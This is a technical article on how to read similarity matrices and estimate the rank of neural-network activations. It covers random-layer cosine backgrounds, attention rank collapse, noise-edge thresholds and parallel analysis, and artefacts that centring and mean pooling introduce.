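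The identity term also depends on having few enough vectors. The quadratic term of f supplies 0.159 of the 0.182. The matrix of squared cosines among vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d(d+1)/2, about 8.4 million when d = 4,096, so with more vectors than that it can't behave like a multiple of the identity. Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar study the regime in which n grows like a power q of the dimension in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025). For vectors spread evenly over a sphere, a polynomial of degree q (rounded down) replaces El Karoui's linear term. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, they prove that degree 4q/3 (rounded down) is enough. Very large samples of tokens therefore lie outside El Karoui's theorem, even if the tokens are random.

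### Repeating the layer

We apply f again to see what a second random layer does. The table shows the results for a pair of orthogonal inputs and a pair with cosine 0.2, which might be two inputs from the same group.

| Random ReLU layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal inputs | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Inputs with cosine 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

After ten layers, the cosine between the outputs for the orthogonal inputs is 0.87, so a background of 0.6 or 0.9 does not show that a network has been trained. The gap between the two rows shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.05, but their order stays the same. Blocks in the similarity matrix of the raw inputs will therefore appear, more faintly, in an untrained network's similarity matrix.

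Since f always increases with c, a very wide random network of this type also preserves the order of similarities, so an input's nearest neighbours should be the same for every random seed. Real architectures come fairly close to this. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image in untrained vision models and found an average overlap of 0.83 between two seeds of the same architecture, and about 0.54 between different families of architecture. If untrained versions of two networks would also agree, agreement between the trained networks is weak evidence that they have learned the same thing.

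### Depth and fixed points

Poole and colleagues used random weights and biases, and mainly tanh activations. The length of an activation vector settles within about four layers. The cosine between two inputs typically takes about 20 layers to approach a fixed point c*, a value that the layer map leaves unchanged. In simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the cosines closely followed the predicted curves.

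The value of c* depends on the balance between biases and weights. The biases are the same for every input, so they pull the activation vectors together, while large weights combined with the nonlinearity push them apart. When the weights are small, c* is 1 and the activation vectors for all inputs end up pointing the same way. As the weights grow, c* falls below 1 and eventually approaches 0. The transition occurs where χ₁, the slope of the layer map at c = 1, equals 1. Two nearly identical inputs become more alike at every layer if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic phase).

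At a fixed point c* between 0 and 1, every pair of distinct inputs has the same cosine, c*, whatever the inputs were. The similarity matrix is then c*J + (1 − c*)I, the equicorrelation matrix of the five-vector example. A deep random network can therefore produce the purest form of the pattern by losing all information about how its inputs were related.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Deep Information Propagation* that the distance from c* shrinks like e^(−l/ξ) after l layers. In the ordered phase, the depth scale ξ is −1/log χ₁, which is 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and 99.5 for χ₁ = 0.99. At the transition, ξ is infinite. The ReLU network above is at this transition because f′(1) = 1, so its cosines approach 1 more slowly than any exponential. Schoenholz and colleagues also trained networks of different depths on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that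 training worked only when the depth was not much greater than ξ. The networks people train in practice therefore tend to start with some of the input's structure intact.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, removes the fixed point at c* = 1. If two copies of the same input pass through the network with different neurons switched off, their cosine falls below 1.

### Attention and rank one

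In a transformer, the attention layers also mix information between tokens. Each attention head replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the sequence, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix. Here the rows of the similarity matrix correspond to tokens in one text, so the theory below does not directly apply to the similarity between two unrelated texts.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that a stack of attention layers alone drives the token vectors towards a single common vector, so that X approaches rank one and every cosine approaches 1. Each token's vector can be split into a part common to all tokens and a remainder of size r. Attention averages the vectors with weights that sum to 1 for each token, so the common part doesn't change. The weights come from scores that compare pairs of tokens, and the only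 part of a score that makes the weights differ between tokens is a product of two remainders, so the weights differ by about r². Averaging remainders of size r with these weights gives results that differ between tokens by about r² × r = r³, which is the size of the new remainder. Leaving out constants, a remainder of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three.

The proof assumes small weights and a small initial remainder, though Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside those conditions. It also leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Every standard transformer has both. Dong and colleagues found that feed-forward layers slow the collapse, and that skip connections largely prevent it by letting some information bypass the averaging. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic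 attention rank decay analysis* (2026) finds the same mechanism in trained transformers, where products of attention matrices get closer to rank one as more matrices are multiplied, and skip connections shorten the products.

For skip connections, however, they prove only that there are infinitely many choices of weights for which the remainder doesn't shrink. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves more generally that an attention layer with a skip connection increases the rank of almost every input that lacks full rank. But this result concerns strict rank, which even a tiny eigenvalue raises, so it helps little in predicting a heatmap.

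For the cosines themselves, the theory of Giorlandino and Goldt is more useful. They consider a random attention layer acting on a very long sequence of very wide vectors. If the query and key weights, which produce the attention scores, are below a critical scale, attention is nearly uniform, every token receives the same average, and any positive average cosine jumps to 1 in a single layer. Above the critical scale, and with vectors of standard length, an average cosine ρ becomes

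ρ/(1 − √(2(1 − ρ))/β),

where β is the scale of the weights. For β = 3, this takes ρ from 0.30 to 0.50. The price is that each token now attends to a few others chosen at random, a failure that they call entropy collapse. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise find that one random attention layer can collapse a long context, and trace it to the gap between the largest component of the attention matrix and the rest.

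Giorlandino and Goldt then add skip connections, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector. Their predictions closely matched the average cosines in an untrained BERT given short stories. The cosines went to 1 when the skip connections were weak, but stayed lower when they were strong. The 60-layer versions that started in either kind of collapse failed to train.

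Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extend the theory in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* to models that generate text, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With random weights, attention in these models roughly averages all the tokens up to the current position. They assume that the Gram matrix of the tokens is a multiple of an equicorrelation matrix, and calculate how one attention layer changes the shared fraction. With their standard starting weights and 1,024 tokens, a shared fraction of 0.5 rises by about 0.026 per attention layer. Measurements in 48-layer networks matched the predicted growth. The growth largely disappeared when they subtracted the averaging part of attention, which is good evidence that averaging causes it.

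Their assumption hides the fact that the background created by averaging is a band that widens along the diagonal. If the token vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, the average of the first i has cosine √(i/j) with the average of the first j, for i less than j. Positions 100 and 121 therefore have cosine 0.91, while positions 100 and 400 have cosine 0.5. It would be easy to mistake this band for evidence that the network keeps track of position.

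The feed-forward layers in these networks use SwiGLU, which multiplies a nonlinear output by a linear one. For orthogonal inputs, the linear factors average to zero, so SwiGLU has no equivalent of ReLU's 0.318. Wang and colleagues calculate that these layers slightly reduce the cosines. The ReLU result therefore doesn't apply to language models that use SwiGLU, and their shared background at initialisation has to come mainly from attention.

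How much the cosines rise depends on where the network normalises. The original Post-Norm design normalises after each skip connection, so attention has the same relative weight at every layer. In Pre-Norm, which has often replaced it, the vector passed along the skip connections keeps growing, so later layers change it less and the cosines rise more slowly. Weakening the skip connection can bring collapse back during training. *Force without transmission* (2026) produced collapse this way in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters. Stronger weight decay and larger starting weights did not cause it while the skip connection was intact.

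Collapse can also be partial. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that GPT-2 Medium has groups of tokens whose cosine similarity to one another is 1, while other tokens remain distinct. These groups would form solid blocks on a heatmap, and L would have a rank above one.

### Dependence, heavy tails and training

El Karoui's theorem requires independent vectors, and tokens in a text are not independent. Repetition alone can change the eigenvalues substantially. Suppose 1,024 vectors in 4,096 dimensions consist of 256 random vectors, each repeated four times. The eigenvalue limits for independent vectors are still 0.25 and 2.25, but the matrix now has 768 eigenvalues of zero and 256 between about 2.25 and 6.25. Anyone who used the upper limit as the threshold for a real component would count roughly 256 components.

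The theorem also assumes that no direction carries a large share of the variance and that extreme values are rare. Trained networks often violate these assumptions. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) describes a few "rogue dimensions" in the speech model wav2vec2, whose entries are so large that they dominate the cosine. If one entry holds 80% of every vector's squared length and the rest is random, the cosines will be close to 0.8 when that entry always has the same sign. When its sign varies, they will be close to 0.8 or −0.8, and the matrix will split into two blocks. El Karoui also warns, in the conclusion, that real datasets may lack the near-orthogonality on which such results depend.

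Training changes the geometry more than any of this. *To Align or Not To Align* found that the image neighbours of a trained network and an untrained one overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.28. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained networks share dimensions with one another far more than expected by chance, but these differ strongly from the dimensions trained networks share. Untrained networks also predicted human similarity judgments with an accuracy of 0.352, only slightly better than the 0.333 expected from guessing, while trained networks reached 0.438.

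## Estimating the rank: methods and tests on data of known rank

"The rank of the background" can mean the number of components that stand out from noise or the number of dimensions that carry most of the variance, and the two can differ widely. For example, if 500 vectors each have 60% of their squared length along one shared direction and their remaining parts are mutually orthogonal, exactly one component stands out, but the participation ratio is 2.8 and the entropy-based effective rank is 23. All three numbers are correct, so a paper that reports one of them as "the rank" should specify which measure it uses.

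### The noise edge

To count components, we need to know which eigenvalues noise alone produces. Suppose the entries of the n vectors are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. If we scale the vectors to length one, nearly all the eigenvalues of S lie between (1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))², by the Marchenko-Pastur law. This range is called the bulk, and eigenvalues clearly outside it are called spikes. For n = 500 and d = 4,096, the bulk runs from 0.42 to 1.82. The limits of 0.25 and 2.25 given earlier for 1,024 vectors come from the same formula.

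An older rule, Kaiser's criterion, counts the eigenvalues above 1. In this example, about 230 of the 500 eigenvalues of pure noise are above 1, so the rule would give about 230 components where there are none.

The upper limit of the bulk, or noise edge, is exact only for infinitely large matrices. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) therefore adds a margin based on the Tracy-Widom law, which describes how far the largest noise eigenvalue is from the edge. The margin is small here, and the largest noise eigenvalue exceeds 1.83 only about one time in 20.

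The independence of the entries matters much more than the size of the matrix. *On Convergence Rates of Spiked Eigenvalue Estimates* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the law in which the ratio of the two dimensions can tend to zero or infinity. This version also allows correlated variables, but when variables are correlated, the position of the edge depends on the correlations and the simple formula no longer holds.

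### When a component becomes visible

Now give all the vectors a shared part that accounts for a fraction c of their squared length, as in the five-vector example, but with random private parts. The shared part contributes an eigenvalue of nc to L, and the noise variance falls to σ² = 1 − c. The standard results, which Sakuma and Valeau (2026) set out in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, say that a component of strength θ produces a spike only if

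θ > σ²√(n/d).

This is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) threshold. Above it, the largest eigenvalue is close to (σ² + θ)(1 + (n/d)σ²/θ), which is more than σ² + θ because the noise inflates it. Below it, the largest eigenvalue is at the noise edge and can't be used to estimate θ.

With θ = nc and small c, the threshold is a mean cosine of about 1/√(nd), or 0.0007 for 500 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The table gives the expected results for several mean cosines. The last column is the squared cosine between the leading eigenvector and the true pattern over inputs, calculated with a formula by Paul, quoted in *How Does Attention Help?* (2026).

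| Mean cosine c | Strength nc | Largest eigenvalue | Match with the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.25 | 1.82 (at the edge) | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6.13 | 0.97 |

A mean cosine of 0.001 is 16 times smaller than the typical cosine of two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and too small to see on a heatmap. It is detectable because the random cosines of the 124,750 pairs of inputs largely cancel. The component accounts for only a thousandth of each vector's squared length, so detecting it is almost no evidence that it is important. Its estimated pattern over inputs is also mostly noise, so interpreting it from the inputs with the largest weights would mean interpreting that noise.

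Nishikawa and colleagues tested a closely related formula on data of known rank. They added noise to a matrix with two components, whose singular values were 3 and 2. (The singular values of a matrix X are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ.) For 100-by-200 matrices, the squared cosines between the estimated and true patterns averaged 0.940 and 0.859, and the formula predicted 0.939 and 0.860. The formula is thus accurate even for matrices much smaller than most similarity matrices, provided the noise is independent.

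Some papers on language models misstate the threshold. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) both give it as θ > σ²(1 + √(n/d)), which is the condition on σ² + θ rather than on θ. In our example, this mistake would raise the smallest detectable mean cosine from 0.0007 to 0.0027.

### Estimating the noise level

The edge of 1.82 applies to noise with variance 1, but the variance is lower when the shared part is large. If c = 0.6, the private parts have variance 0.4 and their bulk runs from 0.17 to 0.73. A second component with an eigenvalue of 1.5 would be well above that bulk but below a threshold of 1.82, so it would not be counted.

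One remedy is to estimate the variance by fitting the Marchenko-Pastur law to the bulk. The result depends somewhat on the fitting method. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two methods on the weight matrices of small image classifiers. For one layer with 1,024 singular values, one method counted 226 above the edge and the other 260. For the same layer in a network trained on an easier dataset, the counts were 51 and 47. Ettori instead sets the variance from a quantile of the eigenvalues and reports that higher quantiles remove more directions, so the count partly depends on the quantile chosen.

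Parallel analysis generates noise from the data instead of using the formula. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is as follows for a table with inputs as rows and neurons as columns.

1. Compute the singular values of the centred table.
2. Shuffle each column independently, so that every neuron keeps its values but they no longer line up with those of other neurons.
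3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and record the 95th percentile of the largest singular value, of the second largest, and so on.
4. Count the singular values of the real table that exceed their percentiles, stopping at the first that doesn't.

The method assumes that the shuffled data are a fair sample of the noise. Shuffling the values within each column leaves the mean vector unchanged, so the method can't detect a shared mean direction, and the mean has to be assessed separately.

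A strong component can also hide weaker ones, which statisticians call shadowing. Shuffling preserves each neuron's total variance, including the part from the strong component. Suppose a contrast between two topics accounts for 60% of the variance and is spread evenly over the neurons. The shuffled data then have a noise edge of 1.82, although the real noise ends at 0.73, so parallel analysis misses the component with eigenvalue 1.5. Deflated versions of parallel analysis remove each component they detect before testing for the next.

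Jha tested these methods on simulated data with a known number of components. The table shows how often each method found exactly 12 components in 2,000 observations of 400 variables. The heavy-tailed noise follows Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian. Jha's own method replaces each value with its rank within its column before shuffling. Bai and Ng's information criterion penalizes each added component.

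| Loadings | Noise | Parallel analysis | Deflated version | Jha's rank version | Information criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All 1 | Heavy-tailed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 20 | Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 20 | Heavy-tailed | 100% | 0% | 100% | 36% |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Gaussian | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixture of 1 and 6 | Heavy-tailed | 0% | 0% | 92% | 51% |

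The mixed rows are probably the most relevant to neural networks, where a few components tend to be far stronger than the rest. Standard parallel analysis never found the right number of components in those rows. The rank version did best overall, but it is not reliable. With 24 components, mixed loadings and Gaussian noise, it never found the right number in the factor model, while the deflated version did so 52% of the time. With 48 components in 200 variables, no method was right more than about a fifth of the time, however strong the components were. Doubling the variables to 400 raised the accuracy of parallel analysis to at least 96% when the loadings were 20.

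### Components worth keeping

Adding a component just above the detection threshold to L increases the reconstruction error, because the component's estimated pattern is mostly wrong. Gavish and Donoho's optimal hard threshold (2014) minimises the squared error of the reconstructed matrix, assuming few components and independent noise of equal variance. In our example it keeps eigenvalues above 2.60, which corresponds to a mean cosine of 0.0028, four times the detection limit. When the noise level is unknown, the rule uses an estimate based on the median singular value.

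Nishikawa and colleagues warn that thresholds derived for infinite matrices can count noise as signal in finite ones. This could happen with a cut-off at the noise edge, but 2.60 is so far above 1.83 that noise of this size would almost never reach it.

ScreeNOT, a later method by Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, allows the noise to be correlated across inputs or neurons. The user supplies an upper limit on the number of components. The method sets aside that many of the largest singular values, estimates the noise distribution from the rest, and computes the cut-off that minimises the error for that distribution. This suits activations better, but the remaining singular values must still be mostly noise.

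Another approach is to hide part of the data and choose the rank that predicts it best. In bi-cross-validation, which Owen and Wang adapted to factor analysis, we pick some inputs and some neurons and hide the block where they meet. We then fit k components to the block with none of those inputs or neurons, and use the two remaining blocks to extend the fit to the hidden one. For example, if a two-by-two table with one component and no noise has top row (hidden, 2) and bottom row (9, 3), the hidden entry must be 2 × 9/3 = 6. With noisy data, we repeat this for many blocks and values of k, and keep the k with the smallest prediction error.

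Held-out prediction doesn't need a formula for the noise edge, but it requires the private parts to be independent. If two inputs are near-duplicates, one helps predict the other's hidden entries, and the method will favour extra components that exist only for such pairs. Hiding entries of the activation table is also safer than hiding entries of S, because every cosine appears twice in S.

### How many dimensions carry the variance

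The entropy-based effective rank treats the eigenvalues as probabilities. Divide each by their sum to get pᵢ, then compute

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) attributes the effective rank to Roy and Vetterli. Like the participation ratio, the effective rank equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but it gives more weight to small eigenvalues. This is why the two differ so much in the example at the start of this section, where the 499 small eigenvalues hold 40% of the total. These eigenvalues hardly affect the participation ratio, because it squares them, but they raise the effective rank from 1 to 23.

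Both measures depend on how many inputs we use. For 500 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions the participation ratio is about 446, although the vectors fill all 4,096 dimensions equally. Chun and colleagues derive a general rule for this bias. If P is the number of inputs, Q the number of neurons and γ the participation ratio we would get with unlimited numbers of both, then the ordinary estimate γ̂ satisfies, on average,

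1/γ̂ ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

If γ = 100 and Q = 4,096, the estimate is about 66 with 200 inputs and about 89 with 1,000. Two papers could therefore report quite different dimensions for the same layer because one used more inputs.

The rule assumes that P, Q and γ are large, and that all inputs and all neurons have similar overall activity. When activity is uneven, Chun and colleagues multiply P and Q by the effective fractions of inputs and neurons that are strongly active. If only a tenth of the 4,096 neurons are strongly active, the effective Q is about 410, and the estimate from 200 inputs falls from 66 to 57. Scaling every vector to length one removes the unevenness between inputs but not between neurons.

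### Leaving out the diagonal

The bias comes from the diagonal of S. The eigenvalues of S sum to n, and their squares sum to the sum of all squared entries of S, so the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared entry. The n diagonal entries are always 1, so they contribute 1/n to this average for any network. With few inputs, this contribution can dominate the average.

Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over products in which the inputs are different. For unit-length vectors without centring, the correction for inputs amounts to leaving out the diagonal:

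corrected participation ratio = 1/(average squared off-diagonal cosine).

In the five-vector example, every off-diagonal cosine is 0.6, so the corrected value is 1/0.36 = 2.78. The ordinary estimate is 2.05 with five vectors and 2.77 with 500 vectors that have the same cosines. For the 500 random vectors, the average squared cosine is 1/4,096, so the corrected value is 4,096, while the ordinary estimate is 446.

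Centring makes the correction longer, because every input contributes to the average being subtracted. Chun and colleagues handle this with additional terms that multiply up to four different inputs, so their estimator needs at least four. They apply the same idea to neurons. A cosine computed from a sample of neurons has random error, and squaring the cosine turns that error into an upward bias. Multiplying contributions from two different neurons avoids this bias. The numerator and denominator of the corrected ratio are both unbiased, but the ratio is still slightly biased.

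They first tested the estimator on simulated data with 50 true dimensions and a little noise. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, their rule predicts that the ordinary estimate will be about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, but was slightly biased in the smallest samples.

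They then applied it to Llama 3, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages, with 4,096 numbers per vector. As expected, correcting for neurons made almost no difference, since all of them were available, and correcting for inputs accounted for nearly all of the change. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the ordinary estimate was necessarily much too low at every layer, because 48 centred vectors span at most 47 dimensions. Even so, both the ordinary and corrected estimates rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Comparing layers on the same inputs is therefore safer than comparing results from different papers.

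The correction assumes that different inputs are independent. Two tokens from one paragraph are different rows of the table but often have similar vectors, and leaving out the diagonal doesn't remove that similarity. When the rows are tokens, it makes sense to leave out all pairs from the same document.

### Does independent noise describe text?

Several recent studies apply the noise edge to language models. Ettori and colleagues use it to detect hallucinations. As a model generates text, they collect the activations for the most recent tokens, compute the eigenvalues, and measure how far their distribution is from the Marchenko-Pastur law. A small recurrent network then classifies the text from 22 such measurements. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

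They argue that the law suitably describes noise in activations because layer normalisation centres them and training makes the dimensions nearly uncorrelated. The first reason is wrong. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's own entries, not the average vector over tokens, and it does not make tokens independent. If all tokens had the same vector before normalisation, they would also have the same vector afterwards, and S would still have rank one.

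The classifier's accuracy also does not show that the reference is right, since a distance from the wrong reference can still be a useful input to a classifier. The researchers produced hallucinations by asking the model questions unrelated to the passage it had been given, so the classifier may partly be detecting the mismatch between question and passage. They also report that the leading eigenvalues were larger for hallucinated text, which is hard to reconcile with their idea that hallucination moves activations towards noise.

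The independent-noise edge can greatly overestimate the number of components when tokens are correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring tokens and halves with each further step. For 500 tokens, the true correlation matrix has about 90 eigenvalues above the noise edge of 1.82. Counting eigenvalues above the edge would therefore give dozens of components, even though the only structure is that each token resembles its neighbours.

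Attention can create dependence of this kind even when its inputs are independent. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, point out that if the vectors entering an attention head are random, the expected Gram matrix of its outputs is proportional to AAᵀ, where A is the matrix of attention weights. Many models have an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. If the inputs were random and every later token gave half its attention to the first token and half to itself, the expected cosine between any two later outputs would be 0.5. For 500 such outputs, the cosine matrix would have an eigenvalue of about 250.

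Kim and colleagues looked for this effect in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, using 16 passages of 512 tokens. They standardised each neuron across tokens, computed the token-by-token matrix of the attention outputs, and measured how much variance lay above the noise edge. The leading eigenvector was often closely aligned with the attention given to sink tokens, far more than a random direction would be. A learned gate after the attention step reduced this alignment and the variance above the edge. So a component can pass every test against independent noise and still come from the architecture.

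*How Does Attention Help?* analyses a theoretical model of sequences and finds that the bulk of the eigenvalues follows the Marchenko-Pastur law only in the limit of an infinite vocabulary. Real vocabularies are finite, so words repeat, which affects the eigenvalues as described earlier.

Eigenvalues inside the bulk may also be useful. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) applied the noise edge to the attention weights of Mistral-7B. Setting the singular values above the edge to zero brought the model close to chance on three benchmarks. Removing the same number from inside the bulk did less damage, but not a negligible amount. This test was on weights, and the equivalent test on activations could turn out differently.

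Ettori did something similar with activations, keeping only the directions above the edge in each layer and retraining the network after each cut. This removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, while accuracy rose by 1.8% on average. Because the network was retrained, it may have learned to do without directions that the original network used, so the result shows only that a smaller network can learn the task.

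### Eigenvalues without a gap

All the methods for counting components work best when a clear gap separates the spikes from the bulk. Language-model activations often have no such gap. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* finds that their eigenvalues follow a power law, with the k-th largest proportional to k^(−α). For feed-forward layers in LLaMA models, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports an α of about 1.1 to 1.3.

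For a noiseless power-law spectrum with α = 1.2 and 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio is 16 and the effective rank is 112. The top eight components explain half the variance, but explaining 90% takes about 560. Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is γ, the top γ components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. Here the top 16 explain only 59%.

Counting spikes doesn't help, because the count depends on the sample size. If we draw 500 Gaussian vectors from this distribution, roughly 35 eigenvalues lie above the noise edge of 1.82. With 5,000 vectors, the edge rises to 4.43 and roughly 100 eigenvalues lie above it. More data will reveal more components, since all 4,096 are real. Minimum trace factor analysis doesn't help either, because it returns a high rank whenever the data are not exactly low-rank.

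A power law may also reflect the text more than the network. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives the decay of the embedding eigenvalues from token frequencies. In the simplest case, every word in the vocabulary has its own orthogonal direction. If word k makes up a fraction pₖ of the text, then S consists of blocks of ones with eigenvalues npₖ. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, so the eigenvalues do too, even though different words have zero cosine similarity.

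*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) measures how well a single power law fits each layer, and interprets a poor fit as a sign of bumps, kinks or plateaus, which are the places to look for distinct groups of components. A straight-looking line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law by itself. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses a better test, on the eigenvalues of a different matrix. It compares five families of curves by information criteria and cross-validation, and restricts its power-law results to ranks 2 to 80.

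### A procedure

For a similarity matrix of activations, the following steps cover both meanings of rank.

1. Remove duplicate inputs. If the rows are tokens, take one token per document where possible, so that the rows are close to independent. Report n, d, the layer and how you chose the inputs.
2. Report the average off-diagonal cosine. Then centre the vectors, scale them back to length one, and do the remaining steps both with and without centring, except that parallel analysis applies only to the centred vectors.
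3. Plot all the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, together with the noise edge and the eigenvalues of shuffled data. *Spectral Lens* (2026) likewise recommends reporting the whole spectrum, or at least several summaries of it.
4. Count components by parallel analysis, removing each one before testing for the next. Repeat the count with ranks in place of the raw values, and report the range if the two disagree.
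5. Repeat the count with half the inputs. If it falls substantially, report how it changes with n instead of giving a single number.
6. For each component you keep, report its share of the total variance. Compute its pattern over inputs separately from two random halves of the neurons, and don't interpret it if the two patterns disagree.
7. Report the participation ratio with and without the correction for sample size, the effective rank, and the number of components needed for 50% and 90% of the variance.

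## Null data: patterns that sampling and preprocessing create

Preparing the data can also create components. Null data, which contain no real structure, show how much each preparation step adds.

### Centring

Take n mutually orthogonal vectors of length one, so that S is the identity. Their average has squared length 1/n. Subtracting it reduces each vector's squared length to 1 − 1/n and changes the inner product of two different vectors from 0 to −1/n. After we scale the vectors back to length one, every pair has the cosine

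−(1/n)/(1 − 1/n) = −1/(n−1).

The cosine between each pair of centred vectors, −1/(n−1), is −0.25 for five vectors and −0.001 for a thousand. The matrix is now n/(n−1)·I − J/(n−1), so subtracting the mean has created a uniform negative background of rank one. The five-vector example with c = 0.6 also has −0.25 for every pair after centring, because centring removes the shared part and leaves only the orthogonal private parts minus their mean. We therefore can't tell from the centred matrix whether the original had a background.

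The average off-diagonal cosine of n unit vectors can't be lower than −1/(n−1). Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, write this average as (‖s‖² − n)/(n(n−1)), where s is the sum of the vectors. The bound follows because ‖s‖² can't be negative.

Individual cosines can fall much further when the vectors form groups. In the six-vector topic example, every cosine was at least 0.6 before centring, but afterwards vectors on the same topic have cosine 0.25 and vectors on different topics have −0.5. A negative cosine in a centred table means roughly that two vectors are less alike than most pairs in the set. Sofroniew and colleagues computed Claude's emotion vectors after subtracting the average emotion, so the negative cosine between joy and sadness is not by itself evidence that the model represents the two as opposites.

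Centring also conflicts with the exact split into L and D. Centred vectors sum to zero, so each is a linear combination of the others, and by the earlier argument none can have a private part. The conflict is slight for large n, because it amounts to a background cosine similarity of −1/(n−1).

Scaling the centred vectors back to length one can even reverse an effect. Liu and Shu re-encoded 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who saw an idea from an AI produced more similar stories. With raw cosines, the effect was 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations, depending on the encoder. After centring and rescaling, it reversed under all three encoders, to between −0.23 and −0.39. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, so their centred vectors were shorter and rescaling stretched them more. When Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared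 distance from its group's average, without rescaling, the original effect returned.

### Averaging over tokens

Mean pooling makes longer texts look more alike. In the earlier model of token vectors as a shared mean plus noise, μ + σε, averaging k tokens divides the noise variance by k, so the average has an expected squared length of ‖μ‖² + σ²d/k. The noise in one text is nearly orthogonal to the noise in another, so the inner product of two averages is about ‖μ‖². For texts of m and k tokens, the expected cosine is then about

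‖μ‖²/√((‖μ‖² + σ²d/m)(‖μ‖² + σ²d/k)),

which rises with either length. With the values that Mitra and Kumar simulated, the cosine of 0.71 at 100 tokens falls to 0.20 at 10 tokens and rises to 0.96 at 1,000. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves a related result without a noise model. Replacing vectors with averages over the same set reduces their mean pairwise distance, and larger averages reduce it more.

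Real texts also have topics. If the tokens in a text all share a component t specific to that text, averaging doesn't shrink t, and the cosine levels off at ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + ‖t‖²) instead of 1. So averaging raises the background cosine but also removes noise that hides real differences between texts.

Liu and Shu measured the effect of text length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They used DeBERTa-v3, a language model never trained to compare texts, and BGE and mpnet, two encoders that were. The average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 for DeBERTa, and from 0.452 to 0.612 for BGE. For mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. Training an encoder to compare texts therefore helps in some cases but not all. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for such encoders on pairs of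 Wikipedia texts. Their score for the collapse that pooling causes was 0.396 for BERT and 0.029 for E5, an encoder built from BERT.

These differences are large enough to produce false findings. An earlier study by Liu reported that comments by conservative users of one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, by 0.0081 relative to the previous trend. Cutting a text from 150 words to 10 changes the cosine by eight times as much. These users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking, and the end of the decline looked like a sudden convergence. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removes the effects of topic, author and date. The replacements reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservative and liberal users. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT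 appeared, and the same check reproduced all of the apparent convergence.

Centring the DeBERTa representations left a different dependence on length, even though a single direction accounted for 99.9% of the average cosine. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average comment, the mean cosine was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, because very short and very long comments each sit in their own region. On a heatmap sorted by length, the short and long comments would appear as two blocks. Comparing only texts of similar length worked better than centring.

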